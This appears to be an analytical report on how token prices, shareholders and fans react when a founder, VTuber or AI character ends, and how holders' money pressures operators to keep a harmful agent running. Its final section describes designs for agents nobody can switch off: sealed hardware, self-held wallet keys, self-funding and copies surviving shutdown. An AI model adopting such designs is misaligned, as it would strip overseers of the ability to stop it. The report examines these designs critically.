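A company's shares are a claim on its future earnings, so the sudden death of a chief executive is a closer parallel to the loss of an AI agent. In *Good and Bad CEOs*, Jenter, Matveyev and Roth (2026) identified 449 chief executives of listed American companies who died in office between 1980 and 2012. Of these deaths, 152 were sudden, with no known prior illness. For the sudden deaths, they calculated the abnormal return, the change in the share price beyond what wider market movements would explain.

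The average fall on the day of the announcement was only 1.72 per cent, and the average change over four days was too small to distinguish from zero. But a tenth of the companies lost at least 13 per cent over those four days, and another tenth gained at least 11 per cent.

| Sudden deaths | Average abnormal return over four days |
|---|---|
| Chief executives under 59 | −3.4% |
| Chief executives over 65 | +4.4% |
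| Young founders | −5.9% |
| Old founders | +7.0% |
| Smallest third of companies | −6.7% |
| Largest third of companies | +1.6% |
| Companies listed within the past six years | −4.0% |
| Companies listed for longer | +0.7% |

Shareholders' judgements were fairly good. Over the next three years, the third of companies with the worst share price reactions failed 8.5 percentage points more often than similar companies whose chief executive had not died. The third of companies with the best reactions failed 5.7 points less often. Age, company size and other recorded characteristics explained only a small part of the differences between companies, so investors must have been using other information about the chief executive.

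These results support the prediction for young founders and small, new companies, which resemble agent tokens more than an old industrial firm does. But the falls are tiny compared with BOB's 48 per cent loss in a day, partly because a company keeps its staff, products and customers, and appoints a successor. *What death can tell* (Nguyen and Nielsen, 2014) explains that the share price reaction measures how much the dead executive was worth to shareholders, after pay, compared with the expected replacement. If a founder adds $30 million to a company's value and the likely successor would add $25 million, the company's market value should fall by only $5 million. If an agent adds the same $30 million to a token's value and nobody takes over its persona, the holders lose all $30 million.

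The same reasoning explains the gains after old founders' deaths, because some successors are better than the founders they replace. An agent's token could likewise rise if holders expected a more capable operator to take over the account.

#### Companies with a famous name

Some of the closest cases to a listed company built around one celebrity come from Italy. Barbi and Bigelli (2026) report in *Death becomes her* that shares in the television group MediaForEurope rose by about 20 per cent in two days when its founder, Silvio Berlusconi, died in June 2023. Shares in the car design firm Pininfarina rose by nearly 20 per cent on the day Andrea Pininfarina died in 2008, and shares in the fashion house Ferragamo rose by more than 7 per cent after Wanda Ferragamo died in 2018.

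In Italian family firms between 1992 and 2023, the death of a controlling shareholder who was also active in the firm raised the share price by an average of 3.6 per cent over three days. The death of a large shareholder who did not control the company produced no clear reaction. Barbi and Bigelli attribute the rise to hopes of a takeover. Heirs are more likely than a founder to sell the family's controlling stake, and under European rules the buyer must offer the other shareholders the same price. More than a third of the firms the deceased had controlled changed hands within ten years.

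Holders of a typical memecoin cannot gain this way. They own no part of the agent, so someone who bought the account from the operator would not have to offer them anything. The Italian companies are also a poor test of dependence on a performer, because their employees could continue to produce the television, car designs and clothes they sold. An agent's token has little to support its value except the agent's continued posting.

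### The false report of Vitalik Buterin's death

At least two false reports of deaths in crypto show how traders react when they are unsure whether someone has died. On 25 June 2017 an anonymous user of the message board 4chan wrote that Vitalik Buterin, the inventor of the Ethereum blockchain, had died in a car crash. Roberts (2017), in *Hoax Over ‘Dead’ Ethereum Founder Spurs $4 Billion Wipe Out*, reported that the market value of ether, Ethereum's currency, fell by about $4 billion. Quartz's *A hoax just caused ethereum to lose $7 billion in market value* gives a higher figure for a period of about 36 hours.

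Both headlines overstate the effect of the hoax about Buterin's death. According to Quartz's *Fake news of a fatal car crash wiped out $4 billion*, ether's price was already falling when the post appeared, and the post gave his death as the reason, calling him "the glue." Ether had also briefly crashed to ten cents on one exchange the week before.

The Next Web's *Ethereum hoax led to $4B in losses* (2017) reports that ether fell from $317 to $286, just under 10 per cent, almost immediately after the false news of Buterin's death. It later reached about $216, a total fall of 32 per cent. Buterin disproved the story the same night, yet CoinDesk's *Proof-of-Life* found ether still falling afterwards, at about $231, and called the connection with the hoax unclear. Crosbie, in Inverse, likewise described a brief dip that levelled out while the wider decline continued. A first fall can set off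 more selling, but the hoax alone probably explains a drop of around 10 per cent at most.

Many traders must have doubted the anonymous post saying Buterin had died, so a small drop does not mean they thought him unimportant. If they gave the post a one in four chance of being true, a 10 per cent fall implies they expected ether to lose 40 per cent if he really had died.

Buterin proved he was alive with a photograph of himself holding a piece of paper that showed the number and hash of a recent Ethereum block. A block is a batch of transactions, and its hash is a long code calculated from its contents. Nobody can know the hash before the block exists, so the photograph had to be new.

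### Jeffy Yu and LLJEFFY

The second false death involved the developer of an AI agent. On 4 May 2025 Jeffy Yu, the co-founder of Zerebro, proposed "legacoins" in a blog post, describing them as memecoins that would define the legacy of someone who had died. Within days his Twitter account announced that a "deadman's switch", a program that acts when its owner stops responding, had launched a legacoin for Yu himself, called LLJEFFY. An obituary appeared online. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Founder of Zerebro token fakes his death, promotes new "legacy" coin* reports that people soon suspected the death was staged.

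Lookonchain (2025), an account that tracks blockchain transactions, reported that LLJEFFY's price soared and soon collapsed. Some people who rushed to buy lost money, including one trader who lost $93,000 in an hour.

Lookonchain also reported that a wallet probably belonging to Yu had sold 35.55 million ZEREBRO, the token of his AI agent, for about $1.27 million. Another crypto founder then published a letter in which Yu apparently admitted to the deception. Protos reported that a journalist from The San Francisco Standard had found him at his parents' house. Some investors later brought a class action against Zerebro's founders.

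Ether fell on news of a death, and LLJEFFY rose. This fits the prediction, because ether's buyers were counting on Buterin's future work, while LLJEFFY was new and its story was about a life that had supposedly ended. But LLJEFFY's value came almost entirely from publicity, so it is not much like a painting. Anyone can launch a coin about a death, and Fortune (2025) reports that one launched after a real death that year reached $2 million and inspired dozens of copies.

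Many buyers of LLJEFFY may never have believed that Yu was dead, and may have bought it only because they expected others to buy. The fall in its price is also hard to interpret, because the ZEREBRO sale suggested both that Yu was alive and that an insider was taking money out. Either would have been a good reason to sell.

The owner of the wallet behind LLJEFFY also tried to make the coin scarcer. According to Lookonchain, the owner kept buying the coin and "burning" it, which means sending it to an address from which nobody can retrieve it. Pénasse and colleagues' theory of art prices suggests why this might raise the price. When fewer pieces are available, the most optimistic collectors can own all of them, and the price no longer has to be low enough to attract anyone else. LLJEFFY's buyers, however, were relying on a wallet owner who might have had other tokens to sell.

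Faking a death to raise prices is an old idea. Pénasse and colleagues retell a story that Rembrandt went into hiding around 1660 and had people spread a rumour that he had died, and that his works then sold for up to three times as much. The story exists in several versions and became the plot of a French play, so it is weak evidence about Rembrandt's prices.

### What carries over to an AI agent

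The effect of frustrated hopes carries over best to AI agents. People who buy a new agent's token are much like collectors who buy a young painter's work because they expect the painter to become famous. If the agent stops posting before it becomes famous, they lose what they paid for that prospect. The burst of attention probably carries over too, at least for an agent that was already well known.

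The scarcity effect that follows an artist's death mostly does not apply to tokens tied to an AI agent. A painter's death ends the supply of new paintings, which are what collectors own, but the number of tokens stays the same when an agent stops posting. GOAT would still have almost a billion tokens in circulation if Truth Terminal never posted again. Scarcity would matter more for something the agent had made and sold in small numbers, such as a signed edition of its writings.

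Even then, buyers would need to believe that the agent had stopped for good. An operator who switches off an agent, like a living painter who promises to stop painting, can reverse the decision, perhaps after the price of the work has gone up. Deleting the model in public would not rule out a restart, because a copy costs little to keep and nobody can prove that none exists.

Other people can also imitate the agent. Ayrey needed fairly little text to give Truth Terminal its character, and its posts are public, so a stranger could train a similar model on them. Some followers would reject the imitation, as collectors reject a forged painting. Others might accept it if it was funny enough, particularly if it posted from the original account. Fans of virtual characters face a similar choice when a new performer takes over a role.

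How far a token falls also depends on how likely holders think the agent is to return, as was probably the case when Twitter suspended BOB's bot. Suppose a token would recover completely if its agent returned, and would otherwise keep a tenth of its value. It falls 45 per cent if holders see a 50 per cent chance of a return, and 81 per cent if they see a 10 per cent chance. A token may therefore fall in several steps over weeks as holders give up hope, and the first day's loss may be much smaller than the eventual one. This is the main reason to be careful about comparing one-day falls with share price reactions to an executive's death, which investors know at once is permanent.

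The operator usually knows more than anyone else about whether the agent will return, and can profit from it. In the example with even odds, an operator who secretly planned a restart could buy tokens at 55 per cent of their former price. If the price recovered fully, the gain would be 82 per cent, before accounting for the effect of the operator's own trades on the price. An operator can stage the end of an agent just by stopping its posts, whereas Yu had to hide and have an obituary published, and a reporter could expose him by finding him at home.

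Buterin's method of proving he was alive would help less with an agent. A post that quotes the latest block hash shows that someone wrote it recently, but the writer could be the old model, a replacement or the operator. Holders also can't prove that an agent is gone. They can check that its account is silent today, but the operator could resume posting next month.

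## Fandoms and brands built on an artificial character

The value around a character usually builds more slowly than a token's price. Most people watch for free, but some go on to pay for a monthly subscription, buy a plush toy or pay to have a message read out. A large audience attracts companies that want the character in an advertisement or a game. They pay for a licence to use its name and appearance for a set period. Fans also draw pictures, edit clips and write songs, which attract more viewers at no cost to the operator.

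Different people own these things, so they lose different things if the character ends.

| Part | Who usually owns it | What happens if the character ends |
|---|---|---|
| Name, design and accounts | The operator or a company | The owner keeps them but may be unable to use them |
| Subscriptions | Fans, for the period they have paid for | Fans lose the remaining time, and the owner loses renewals |
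| Merchandise | Buyers own what they bought, and the company or its partners own the stock | Buyers keep their goods, but the stock may become hard to sell |
| Licences | Business partners, for a set period | Partners lose what they spent on campaigns |
| Fan works | Fans own what they added, and the company owns the character | The works survive, usually with a shrinking audience |
| Attachment | Nobody | Fans cannot sell it or transfer it |

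A company that controls a character's accounts can make these losses worse by withdrawing the archive. In February 2024 the Japanese agency Anycolor dismissed the performer behind Selen Tatsuki, one of its virtual YouTubers, or VTubers, who stream as animated characters. Anime News Network (2024) reported that Anycolor would close the paid memberships on her channel, make her social media accounts private and gradually stop selling her merchandise. Fans lost many of her old posts as well as any new ones.

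### Neuro-sama and its operator

Neuro-sama is a VTuber with no human performer. A language model writes its lines, a speech program reads them aloud, and an animated girl appears on screen. The British programmer who runs it, known only as Vedal, often appears on the streams. The character has about 1.01 million followers on the streaming site Twitch, 1.13 million on the Chinese site Bilibili and 926,000 subscribers on YouTube.

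Neuro-sama's paying audience is harder to measure. Twitch viewers can buy monthly channel subscriptions for themselves or for other viewers. Around the start of January 2026, Neuro-sama's channel went from about 7,500 subscriptions to more than 150,000 in five days and reached about 162,000, according to Spilled's *Vedal987 hits 162,000 active Twitch subscriptions and becomes the platform’s most-subscribed channel*. TechRadar's *Twitch’s most subscribed streamer is not human* put the leading human streamer at about 74,000. About 158,000 of Neuro-sama's subscriptions were gifts, however, which usually last a month. *Jynxzi dethrones Vedal987’s AI VTuber Neuro-sama as most-subscribed Twitch streamer* (Horetski, 2026) reported on 26 January that a human streamer had retaken first place with 81,676 subscriptions. Neuro-sama's total had therefore fallen by at least about half within weeks, although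 the character was still streaming.

Tubefilter estimated that Vedal earned more than $200,000 from one of these bursts in January 2025. PCGamesN reported that the official account of the video game Valorant added more than 18,000 gift subscriptions, so not all of the money came from fans.

In *My Favorite Streamer is an LLM*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2025) investigated why people pay. They surveyed 334 fans, interviewed 12, and compared about 20 hours of Neuro-sama's streams with slightly longer samples from two human VTubers. Viewers sent Neuro-sama about 41 paid messages an hour, compared with about 12 for each human streamer. About 85 per cent of the paid messages sent to Neuro-sama were attempts to steer the stream, such as questions or instructions. More than half of those sent to the human streamers were reactions to something the streamer had already said or done.

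These fans pay for a chance to influence what happens next, so if Neuro-sama stopped streaming, income from paid messages would stop immediately and most subscriptions would probably lapse within a month or two. Merchandise might sell for longer. Old clips could still attract new viewers, since 96 per cent of the fans surveyed discovered the character through video-site recommendations, but they would have no streams to pay for.

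Ye and colleagues' conclusion that Neuro-sama's income is unusually stable is doubtful. They base it on earnings from paid messages, which varied less from stream to stream for Neuro-sama than for the two humans. But they deliberately left out streams with special events, although their own survey found that fans paid mainly on special occasions. They also left out subscriptions, where the largest swings occurred. They recruited survey respondents through fan groups, so the respondents were enthusiasts, more than half of whom watched almost every day.

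The survey suggests that the fandom could survive a change of model. Vedal has upgraded the character's intelligence and voice several times, and 83 per cent of respondents still saw a coherent personality. One told the interviewers that "the core Neuro-sama is still there". A change of operator would be riskier. Among fans who had paid, 81 per cent wanted to show affection for Neuro-sama, but 77 per cent also wanted to support Vedal and his work. Some of that support might follow him to another project, but it would be unlikely to go to a stranger who took over the channel.

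### Lil Miquela and Hatsune Miku

Lil Miquela, a computer-generated young woman who has appeared on Instagram since 2016, depends much less on any one person. Staff at Brud, the Los Angeles start-up that created the character, planned the pictures and wrote the captions. Prada, Calvin Klein and Samsung have used the character in promotions. The blockchain company Dapper Labs bought Brud in 2021. The account has more than two million followers, but Dapper Labs is a private company, so no public financial statements show what the character earns.

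Followers rarely know who wrote a particular caption, so the owner can replace a writer without an obvious break. The character can outlast any employee, and the sale of Brud shows that it can also outlast its first owner. But some company still has to pay for new material. If the owner stopped, sponsors would lose what they had spent on planned campaigns, and followers would lose a story that nobody else had the right to continue commercially.

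Hatsune Miku began in 2007 as singing software from Crypton Future Media, a Sapporo company, with a drawing of a teenage singer on the box. Anyone who buys the software can have Miku's voice sing songs they write. Crypton lets fans use the character in non-commercial works under a published licence and charges companies for commercial use. Users have made well over 100,000 songs, and official concerts use the best-known ones.

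So many people write songs for Hatsune Miku that no single songwriter is essential. The songwriter wowaka, whose "Rolling Girl" is one of the best-known Miku songs, died in 2019. His fans lost the songs he would have written, but other people kept writing for Miku. Crypton's withdrawal would do more damage, because the company organises concerts and sells licences. Even then, people who already had the software could probably keep making songs, and listeners would expect those songs to sound different from one another.

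Unlike Neuro-sama, however, Miku does not answer viewers' questions or remember their birthdays. Live conversation makes Neuro-sama's fans feel that they know the character, but it also means they depend on someone running it every day.

### Share prices after a VTuber leaves

Vedal's project has no shares, so the nearest stock-market evidence comes from Anycolor and its rival Cover, two listed agencies whose VTubers have human performers.

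Selen Tatsuki had nearly 750,000 YouTube subscribers when Anycolor dismissed her on 5 February 2024, citing breaches of contract. She accused the agency of bullying. Siliconera reported that Anycolor then told investors the effect on its results would be "negligible". Many fans were offended, and the chief executive, Riku Tazumi, apologised in a video. According to a transcript from ITmedia, he said the notice had been a response to investors and called Selen "integral to the growth of NIJISANJI EN", the agency's English-language branch.

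Anycolor's shares reached 3,850 yen on the afternoon the company dismissed Selen, according to Niche Gamer's *Anycolor stocks continue to fall after terminating Selen Tatsuki* (2024). By 14 March they were at 3,140 yen, 18 per cent lower, while the Nikkei 225, an index of large Japanese companies, had risen by about 7 per cent. *Here's why Anycolor stock slid over 5% in one day* (2024) links one of the falls in those weeks to another performer, Moira, who had announced a year-long break.

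The biggest drop followed the company's quarterly results. Siliconera (2024) reported that the shares fell from 3,140 to 2,451 yen on 15 March, a loss of 22 per cent. The Nikkei barely moved that day. The timing suggests that losing Selen did not cause the fall, because the English branch's revenue had already dropped by 40 per cent, to 1.17 billion yen, in a quarter that ended before her dismissal.

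Anycolor attributed the decline to unusually strong sales of certain products a year earlier, according to Automaton's *Anycolor’s stocks plummet as Nijisanji EN underperforms*. Selen's absence since late December may have cost the branch some income, but one performer's absence for part of a quarter is unlikely to explain most of the decline. Investors may also have expected the dispute to drive away more fans. According to Siliconera's *Anycolor Finance Report Discusses Selen And Nijisanji EN*, Anycolor acknowledged in its report that the branch needed to give its performers more support and a more stable management environment.

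Cover's loss of Gawr Gura is easier to interpret, because the news did not coincide with poor results. On 16 April 2025 the performer announced that she would leave Cover's agency, Hololive, on 1 May. She cited "disagreements with management", according to Sportskeeda's *Hololive announces popular VTuber Gawr Gura's graduation*. Tokyo Weekender reported that Cover's shares fell about 10 per cent from the previous day's close of 2,366 yen. The Nikkei fell about 1 per cent that day, so Cover's shares fell about 9 percentage points more than the market.

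This is about five times the average fall that Jenter and colleagues found on the day companies announced a chief executive's sudden death. But reporters noticed Gura's departure partly because the shares fell so far, so it is probably an extreme case. Investors may also have feared that other stars would leave over the same disagreements. On the other hand, Cover still had dozens of VTubers, and a company with only one would presumably have lost far more.

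The two departures left the agencies with characters they owned but could not easily use. Tubefilter's *After Gawr Gura’s split with Hololive, what’s next* (2025) notes that Cover would keep control of the Gura character after the performer left. Selen's performer was soon streaming independently as Dokibird, and Niche Gamer directed her fans there. They could keep following the same person under a new name and design. If an AI character's operator shuts it down and keeps the model private, fans have no performer to follow.

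### Kizuna AI's suspension and return

Kizuna AI is a character who claims to be an artificial intelligence but is performed by a human, the voice actor Nozomi Kasuga. It first appeared in November 2016 and was the most-subscribed VTuber on YouTube until 2021, with more than 4 million subscribers across three channels.

Activ8, the company behind Kizuna AI, brought in additional voice actors in 2019. This might have made the character less dependent on Kasuga, but many fans objected, and Activ8 later turned the extra versions into separate characters. It suspended Kizuna AI after an online concert in February 2022. During the break, it offered singing software based on the character's voice, so people could make new songs much as they do with Miku. Kizuna AI returned in February 2025, mainly to make music.

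The main channel still has 3.13 million subscribers, but that is a poor measure of how many people still care, because a YouTube subscription is free and people rarely bother to cancel one. Fans' past reactions are more informative. They tolerated three years of near silence from the original performer better than they had tolerated regular videos with other voices. A company that replaces a character's performer to protect the character may therefore damage it.

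Activ8 also had advantages during the suspension that few token projects would have. It gave notice, kept its rights and left the old videos online. It could wait because a dormant character costs little to keep, whereas token holders can sell at any time and drain the token's liquidity pool.

### Grief, lost access and lost income

When a character ends or changes, followers may grieve for something they felt close to, lose access to something they relied on or had paid for, or lose income they earned from the character or with its help. The same person may suffer all three losses. A refund can compensate for some lost access but does little for grief.

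The best-studied case is Replika, an app in which each user talks to a personal AI companion. In February 2023 an Italian regulator ordered the app's developer to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content. In response, the company removed erotic role play for all users. The companions still worked, but they answered sexual messages with phrases such as "let's change the subject". In late March the company let people who had joined before February switch back to the earlier version.

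De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, analysed 12,793 Reddit posts from January and February 2023. After the app update, negative posts rose from about 23 to 141 a day, and positive ones from 24 to 60. The researchers also read 100 posts that software had labelled sad, to check the labels. They found that 65 explicitly expressed sadness, and 40 linked it to the complete loss of the user's companion.

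The evidence on mental health is weaker. The share of posts containing words associated with mental health problems rose fivefold, from 0.13 to 0.65 per cent, but the number of such posts rose from only 4 to 63. When the researchers read 100 posts related to serious effects such as depression, only 34 explicitly mentioned mental health struggles.

The number of posts mentioning refunds rose from 3 to 321. These posts are closer to complaints about lost access, since erotic role play was a paid feature and some users had bought lifetime subscriptions for $299.99.

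De Freitas and colleagues also randomly assigned 320 users of companion apps to imagine different scenarios and rate how much they would mourn on a 100-point scale. The average was 51 for users who imagined that an update had made their companion cold and distant, 39 if they could switch back to the old version, and 8 if nothing had changed. These predictions may not match how people would really feel, but because the assignment was random, the coldness must have caused the difference in the answers.

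In another experiment, users expected to mourn even after an upgrade if it let their companion be in love with hundreds of other people at the same time. An improvement to the software can therefore feel like a loss.

#### The campaigns to keep GPT-4o

Something similar happened with OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, which was not sold as a companion. OpenAI removed one of its models, GPT-4o, on 7 August 2025, when it introduced GPT-5. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying customers. It announced GPT-4o's retirement on 29 January 2026 and withdrew the model from ChatGPT on 13 February.

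*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English-language posts from 381 accounts during the first protest. Two researchers read and coded every post. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to GPT-4o, and 13 per cent described dependence on it for work or other practical tasks. Nearly half of the posts in the second group also expressed attachment, so grief and lost access are hard to separate even in a single post. Some users lost income or feared they would. One creative professional who had used the model as a business partner called its sudden removal "a huge blow to business".

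In a much larger study, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts made by 6,270 accounts from August 2025 to March 2026 and classified them with GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the withdrawn model. About 40 per cent of the posts with usable text gave an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o.

| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
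| Trust and a continuing relationship | 37% |
| Style and quality of its replies | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28% |
| Public value and social ethics | 25% |
| Personalised support and shared history | 11% |

A post could have up to two reasons. Both studies count posts by people who used a protest hashtag, and the accounts in Wu's study posted about ten times each on average. The studies describe what campaigners cared about, but cannot show what share of ChatGPT's users felt any loss.

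*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested campaigners' complaints that GPT-4o's successors were cold and, as its title suggests, disputes that they had less empathy. If that is right, users may have been wrong about the cause of their distress, but the distress could still have been real. De Freitas and colleagues' experiments suggest that people mourn when they think a particular companion has gone, and an equally kind replacement is still a different companion.

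#### Effects across many platforms

In *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) looked for effects that go beyond one product. They compiled 30 cases in which a company changed or ended an AI companion and analysed 19 of them, using 7.1 million posts and comments from Reddit communities about the products. For each case they compared the 90 days before the change with the 14 days after it. They used three unrelated communities to control for wider changes in mood.

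After a typical change, the odds that a post contained language associated with anxiety rose by about 10 per cent, and the odds that it contained suicidal language rose by about 11.5 per cent. The second estimate is less certain because its plausible range includes a small decrease. Suicidal language increased more when a company removed something users needed to continue the relationship, such as a model or a type of conversation, than when it only made the service less convenient.

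These results measure a community's language, and a few very active members could influence them. Except for complete losses of access, the researchers included only changes that had provoked a documented negative reaction, so the averages probably exaggerate the effect of an ordinary update. Two weeks is too short to show how long the distress lasts. Even so, the study makes it unlikely that Replika and GPT-4o were isolated cases.

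Uncertainty about whether the companion will return may prolong the distress. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), a study of online companion communities, found that users who thought a change was reversible could get stuck repeatedly trying to fix it. Users who had ended the relationship themselves showed more signs of closure.

Most followers would lose little money if a character stopped posting. A monthly subscriber to Neuro-sama would lose at most the rest of that month's subscription. Vedal would lose far more income, and so might people who edit clips or make merchandise. But how much people have spent on a character doesn't reliably predict how much its end will hurt them.

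### Which characters outlast one source

A character outlasts its original source if someone else can make what the audience values, has permission to make it, and is accepted by the audience. Hatsune Miku meets all three conditions. Users have the software, Crypton's licence lets them publish non-commercial works, and fans never expected every song to come from one person. Crypton set this up at the start, which was probably important. Activ8 tried to add performers after fans had grown attached to one voice, but failed.

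Lil Miquela meets the conditions as long as a company owns the character and pays for new material, because followers are used to work by an anonymous team. Gawr Gura does not meet the third condition because fans would probably reject a new performer, even though Cover has the legal right to hire one.

Neuro-sama is currently fragile because one person, Vedal, runs it, but it would be easier to hand over than a character like Gura, who depends on a human performer's voice, memory and sense of humour. Vedal could give a successor the model, the voice, the stored memories and the accounts, and the character might sound the same afterwards. Fans who pay partly to support Vedal would still lose something, but the rest of the fandom could plausibly survive. If he disappeared without handing anything over, an imitator would have only the public recordings to work from and no right to use the name.

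Private companions are the hardest to replace. Thousands of people can share Miku, and a new song by a stranger may please them all, but a Replika user values a history that nobody else took part in, so other users' work cannot replace it. That relationship can outlast the company only if the user can move the companion's memories to a model that behaves in much the same way. The campaign for GPT-4o suggests that many users would notice if the new model behaved differently.

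## How holders' losses become a reason to keep an agent running

Suppose an AI agent with a valuable token begins to do harm, perhaps by recommending scams to its followers. Its operator can switch it off, but the token's holders would lose money, and the operator is probably one of them. Outside holders' money can therefore influence the decision even though they have no formal say in it.

### The operator's decision

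Let H be the harm that stopping the agent would prevent, and L the real loss that stopping would cause, leaving out paper gains and transfers between traders. Society gains from stopping if

H > L

The operator compares different amounts. Let b be the fraction of the harm that the operator bears, for instance through a damaged reputation, and C the operator's private cost of stopping, such as the fall in value of their own tokens. A self-interested operator stops only if

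bH > C

Suppose stopping an agent would prevent $5 million of harm and cause $1 million of real loss, leaving society $4 million better off. If the operator bears only 10 per cent of the harm and holds $2 million in tokens that a shutdown would make worthless, stopping would save the operator $0.5 million but lose it $2 million, so it keeps the agent running. The operator would gain by stopping only if the harm exceeded $20 million or its share of the harm exceeded 40 per cent.

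A rising price widens the gap. The listed value of the operator's tokens rises in step with the price, while the real loss usually grows more slowly because much of the new wealth exists only on paper. The table assumes that the operator has 2 per cent of the tokens and bears 10 per cent of the harm, and that the real loss grows with the money in the token's liquidity pool, which rises with the square root of the price. As in the earlier example, the pool contains $1 million when the market capitalisation is $100 million.

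| Market capitalisation | Harm above which society gains from stopping | Harm above which the operator stops, valuing tokens at the listed price | Harm above which the operator stops, valuing tokens at what a sale would bring in |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25 million | $0.5 million | $5 million | $2.5 million |
| $100 million | $1 million | $20 million | $6.7 million |
| $400 million | $2 million | $80 million | $16 million |

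The last column is lower because selling 2 per cent of the supply at once would push the price down. At the lowest price, an operator who accounts for that drop still tolerates five times as much harm as society should, and at the highest price, eight times as much. The harm may also grow, since a more famous agent reaches more people.

An operator could escape the conflict by selling before the shutdown, but the buyers would then take the loss. An operator who is unwilling to do that has more to lose by stopping than one who is willing. Ayrey disclosed on 21 October 2024 that he owned 1.25 million GOAT. In a statement quoted in IQ.wiki's *Goatseus Maximus (GOAT)*, he said that he hoped to benefit from the coin but that trading on his inside knowledge would go against his integrity. Selling before an unannounced shutdown would presumably have counted as such trading.

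At GOAT's peak a month later, those tokens had a listed value of $1.7 million. By about late October 2026 they would have been worth less than $18,000 if he still had them all, though BeInCrypto reported that he had planned to give some away. If he bore a tenth of any harm, the harm needed to outweigh the value of his tokens would have fallen from $17 million to about $176,000. So the financial pressure to keep an agent running is strongest when the agent has the most attention, and it falls as the token's price falls.

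Traders also tied the bot's finances to the price of GOAT. Blockworks reported that they got a wallet address from Truth Terminal and sent it nearly two million GOAT. Ayrey later sold the bot's holdings of another memecoin, Fartcoin, privately and on condition that the tokens be "held responsibly", according to Jakobson's *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI’s Future*. A private sale to patient buyers lowers the price less than a sale into a liquidity pool, so he may well have been considering other holders. However, there is no public evidence that any of these tokens affected a decision about switching Truth Terminal off.

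### Fees for people who never asked for a token

Operators can have a financial interest in a token without owning any of it. The Defiant's *Bags Launchpad Activity Surges After GAS Token Soars 700%* explains that Bags, the site where GAS and RALPH began, pays out fees equal to 1 per cent of each coin's trading volume. According to BeInCrypto, Yegge wrote that he received 99 per cent of the fees from GAS "thanks to the person who set up the GAS coin". His fees of about $300,000 imply roughly $30 million of trading.

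The Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine, quoted in *Funding Open Source?* (DSHR's Blog, 2026), presumed that whoever assigned the fees to Yegge had kept plenty of GAS to sell once his posts raised the price. Someone then launched a coin named after a joke in Levine's column and assigned its fees to him. The fees had reached about $9,500 by noon the next day, but Levine refused to collect them and promised never to write about the coin again.

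Operators can also turn their fees into holdings. Crypto Valley Journal reported that Geoffrey Huntley used his fees from the RALPH token to buy more RALPH and add to its liquidity pool. If the token collapses, an operator who does this loses the fees already reinvested as well as future ones.

Yegge did not promote GAS for long, despite the fees. When he withdrew, he told holders that the money had been "hard to duck", according to The Defiant. But the price was already falling, so he had less to gain by staying. Gas Town and Huntley's technique also have no persona that could be stopped from posting. These cases are good evidence that people will promote a token for outsiders' money, but they don't show that such money keeps a harmful agent running.

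### Complaints, threats and lawsuits

Complaints brought back GPT-4o for six months, although the protesters were users with no token to protect.

Token traders mostly ask developers for more work and more publicity. SolanaFloor reported that Ansem, a well-known trader who had promoted GAS, told Yegge to "just code" and leave the promotion to others. A developer who gets such requests, however friendly they sound, learns that other people's money now depends on what he does next.

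Pressure from traders can also make an operator want to quit. Peter Steinberger said in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for OpenClaw* that crypto traders spammed his project's chat server about every half hour, filled his notifications and urged him to claim fees he did not want. He called it the worst online harassment he had experienced. Fortune (2026) reported that he was also exhausted from acting as his own legal and security team and was close to deleting the project.

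He kept the project because of the volunteers who had contributed. "They had plans with it, and they put time in it," he told Fridman. This is the clearest account of an operator keeping an agent project alive for the sake of other people's investment, but the volunteers had invested work, and the token traders had nearly driven him to end the project.

Threats are harder to document because founders have reasons to exaggerate them. Web3 Is Going Just Great quotes Jeffy Yu's apparent letter of confession, which described faking his death as his "only viable exit from persistent harassment, blackmail, and threats". Gizmodo's *Crypto Founder Jeffy Yu Faked His Own Death on a Live Stream* reports that when a reporter found him, he again said people had harassed him and published his personal details. ZEREBRO was sold from a wallet that was probably his, so he may have been both frightened and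 cashing in.

After the crypto fund Three Arrows Capital collapsed in 2022, a lawyer for its founders wrote that they and their families had received threats of physical violence. Fortune (2022) considered this plausible because someone had harassed the wife of another founder, Do Kwon, after his cryptocurrency failed. An AI agent's operator who knows of such cases may see personal danger as another reason not to stop the agent. But no published case shows an operator keeping an agent running because of a threat.

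Lawsuits can give an operator a reason to keep an agent running or a reason to stop it. If an operator sees a 20 per cent chance that stopping will lead to a $3 million claim from holders, that adds $600,000 to C. A claim from people the agent has harmed raises b instead, which makes stopping more attractive. In the one well-documented case, the suit against Eliza Labs came after the company had announced its closure, and the settlement left less money for anyone who wanted to continue. It is unknown whether fear of a similar suit has kept any agent running.

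### Agents designed to have no off switch

All these pressures act on someone who can still turn the agent off. Some developers are trying to build agents that nobody can turn off, using a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer's processor. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) lists four protections: the hardware checks the code before running it, stops the machine's owner from reading its memory, protects incoming data and encrypts what it stores. Outsiders can also verify which program is running inside.

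An agent can create its wallet's secret key inside such an environment and keep it there. According to *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), even the person who launched the agent cannot then extract the key or sign transactions for it. The agent pays for computing from its earnings and stops if it runs out of money, but anyone can revive it by sending more. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026) describes agents on Spore.fun, the experiment in which agents have their own tokens and "children", as running with no human able to stop them.

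Both works use speculative design, which explores possible futures by imagining them in detail, so they are better guides to what developers want than to how reliably the technology works. None of the hardware's four protections keeps the machine switched on. Its owner can still unplug it, and the agent then continues only if another machine has what it needs to take over. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, similarly points out that a wallet lets an agent spend money without asking anyone, but the operator may still be able to shut down the model or the servers it runs on.

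*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) separates these abilities into four levels. At the first level, a human pays the bills and can end the agent by closing a program. At the second, the agent covers its own costs but still depends on a particular host or account, and shutting down that host or account stops the agent however much money it has. At the third, copies elsewhere can keep running after one is shut down. At the fourth, the agent also adapts when platforms or markets change.

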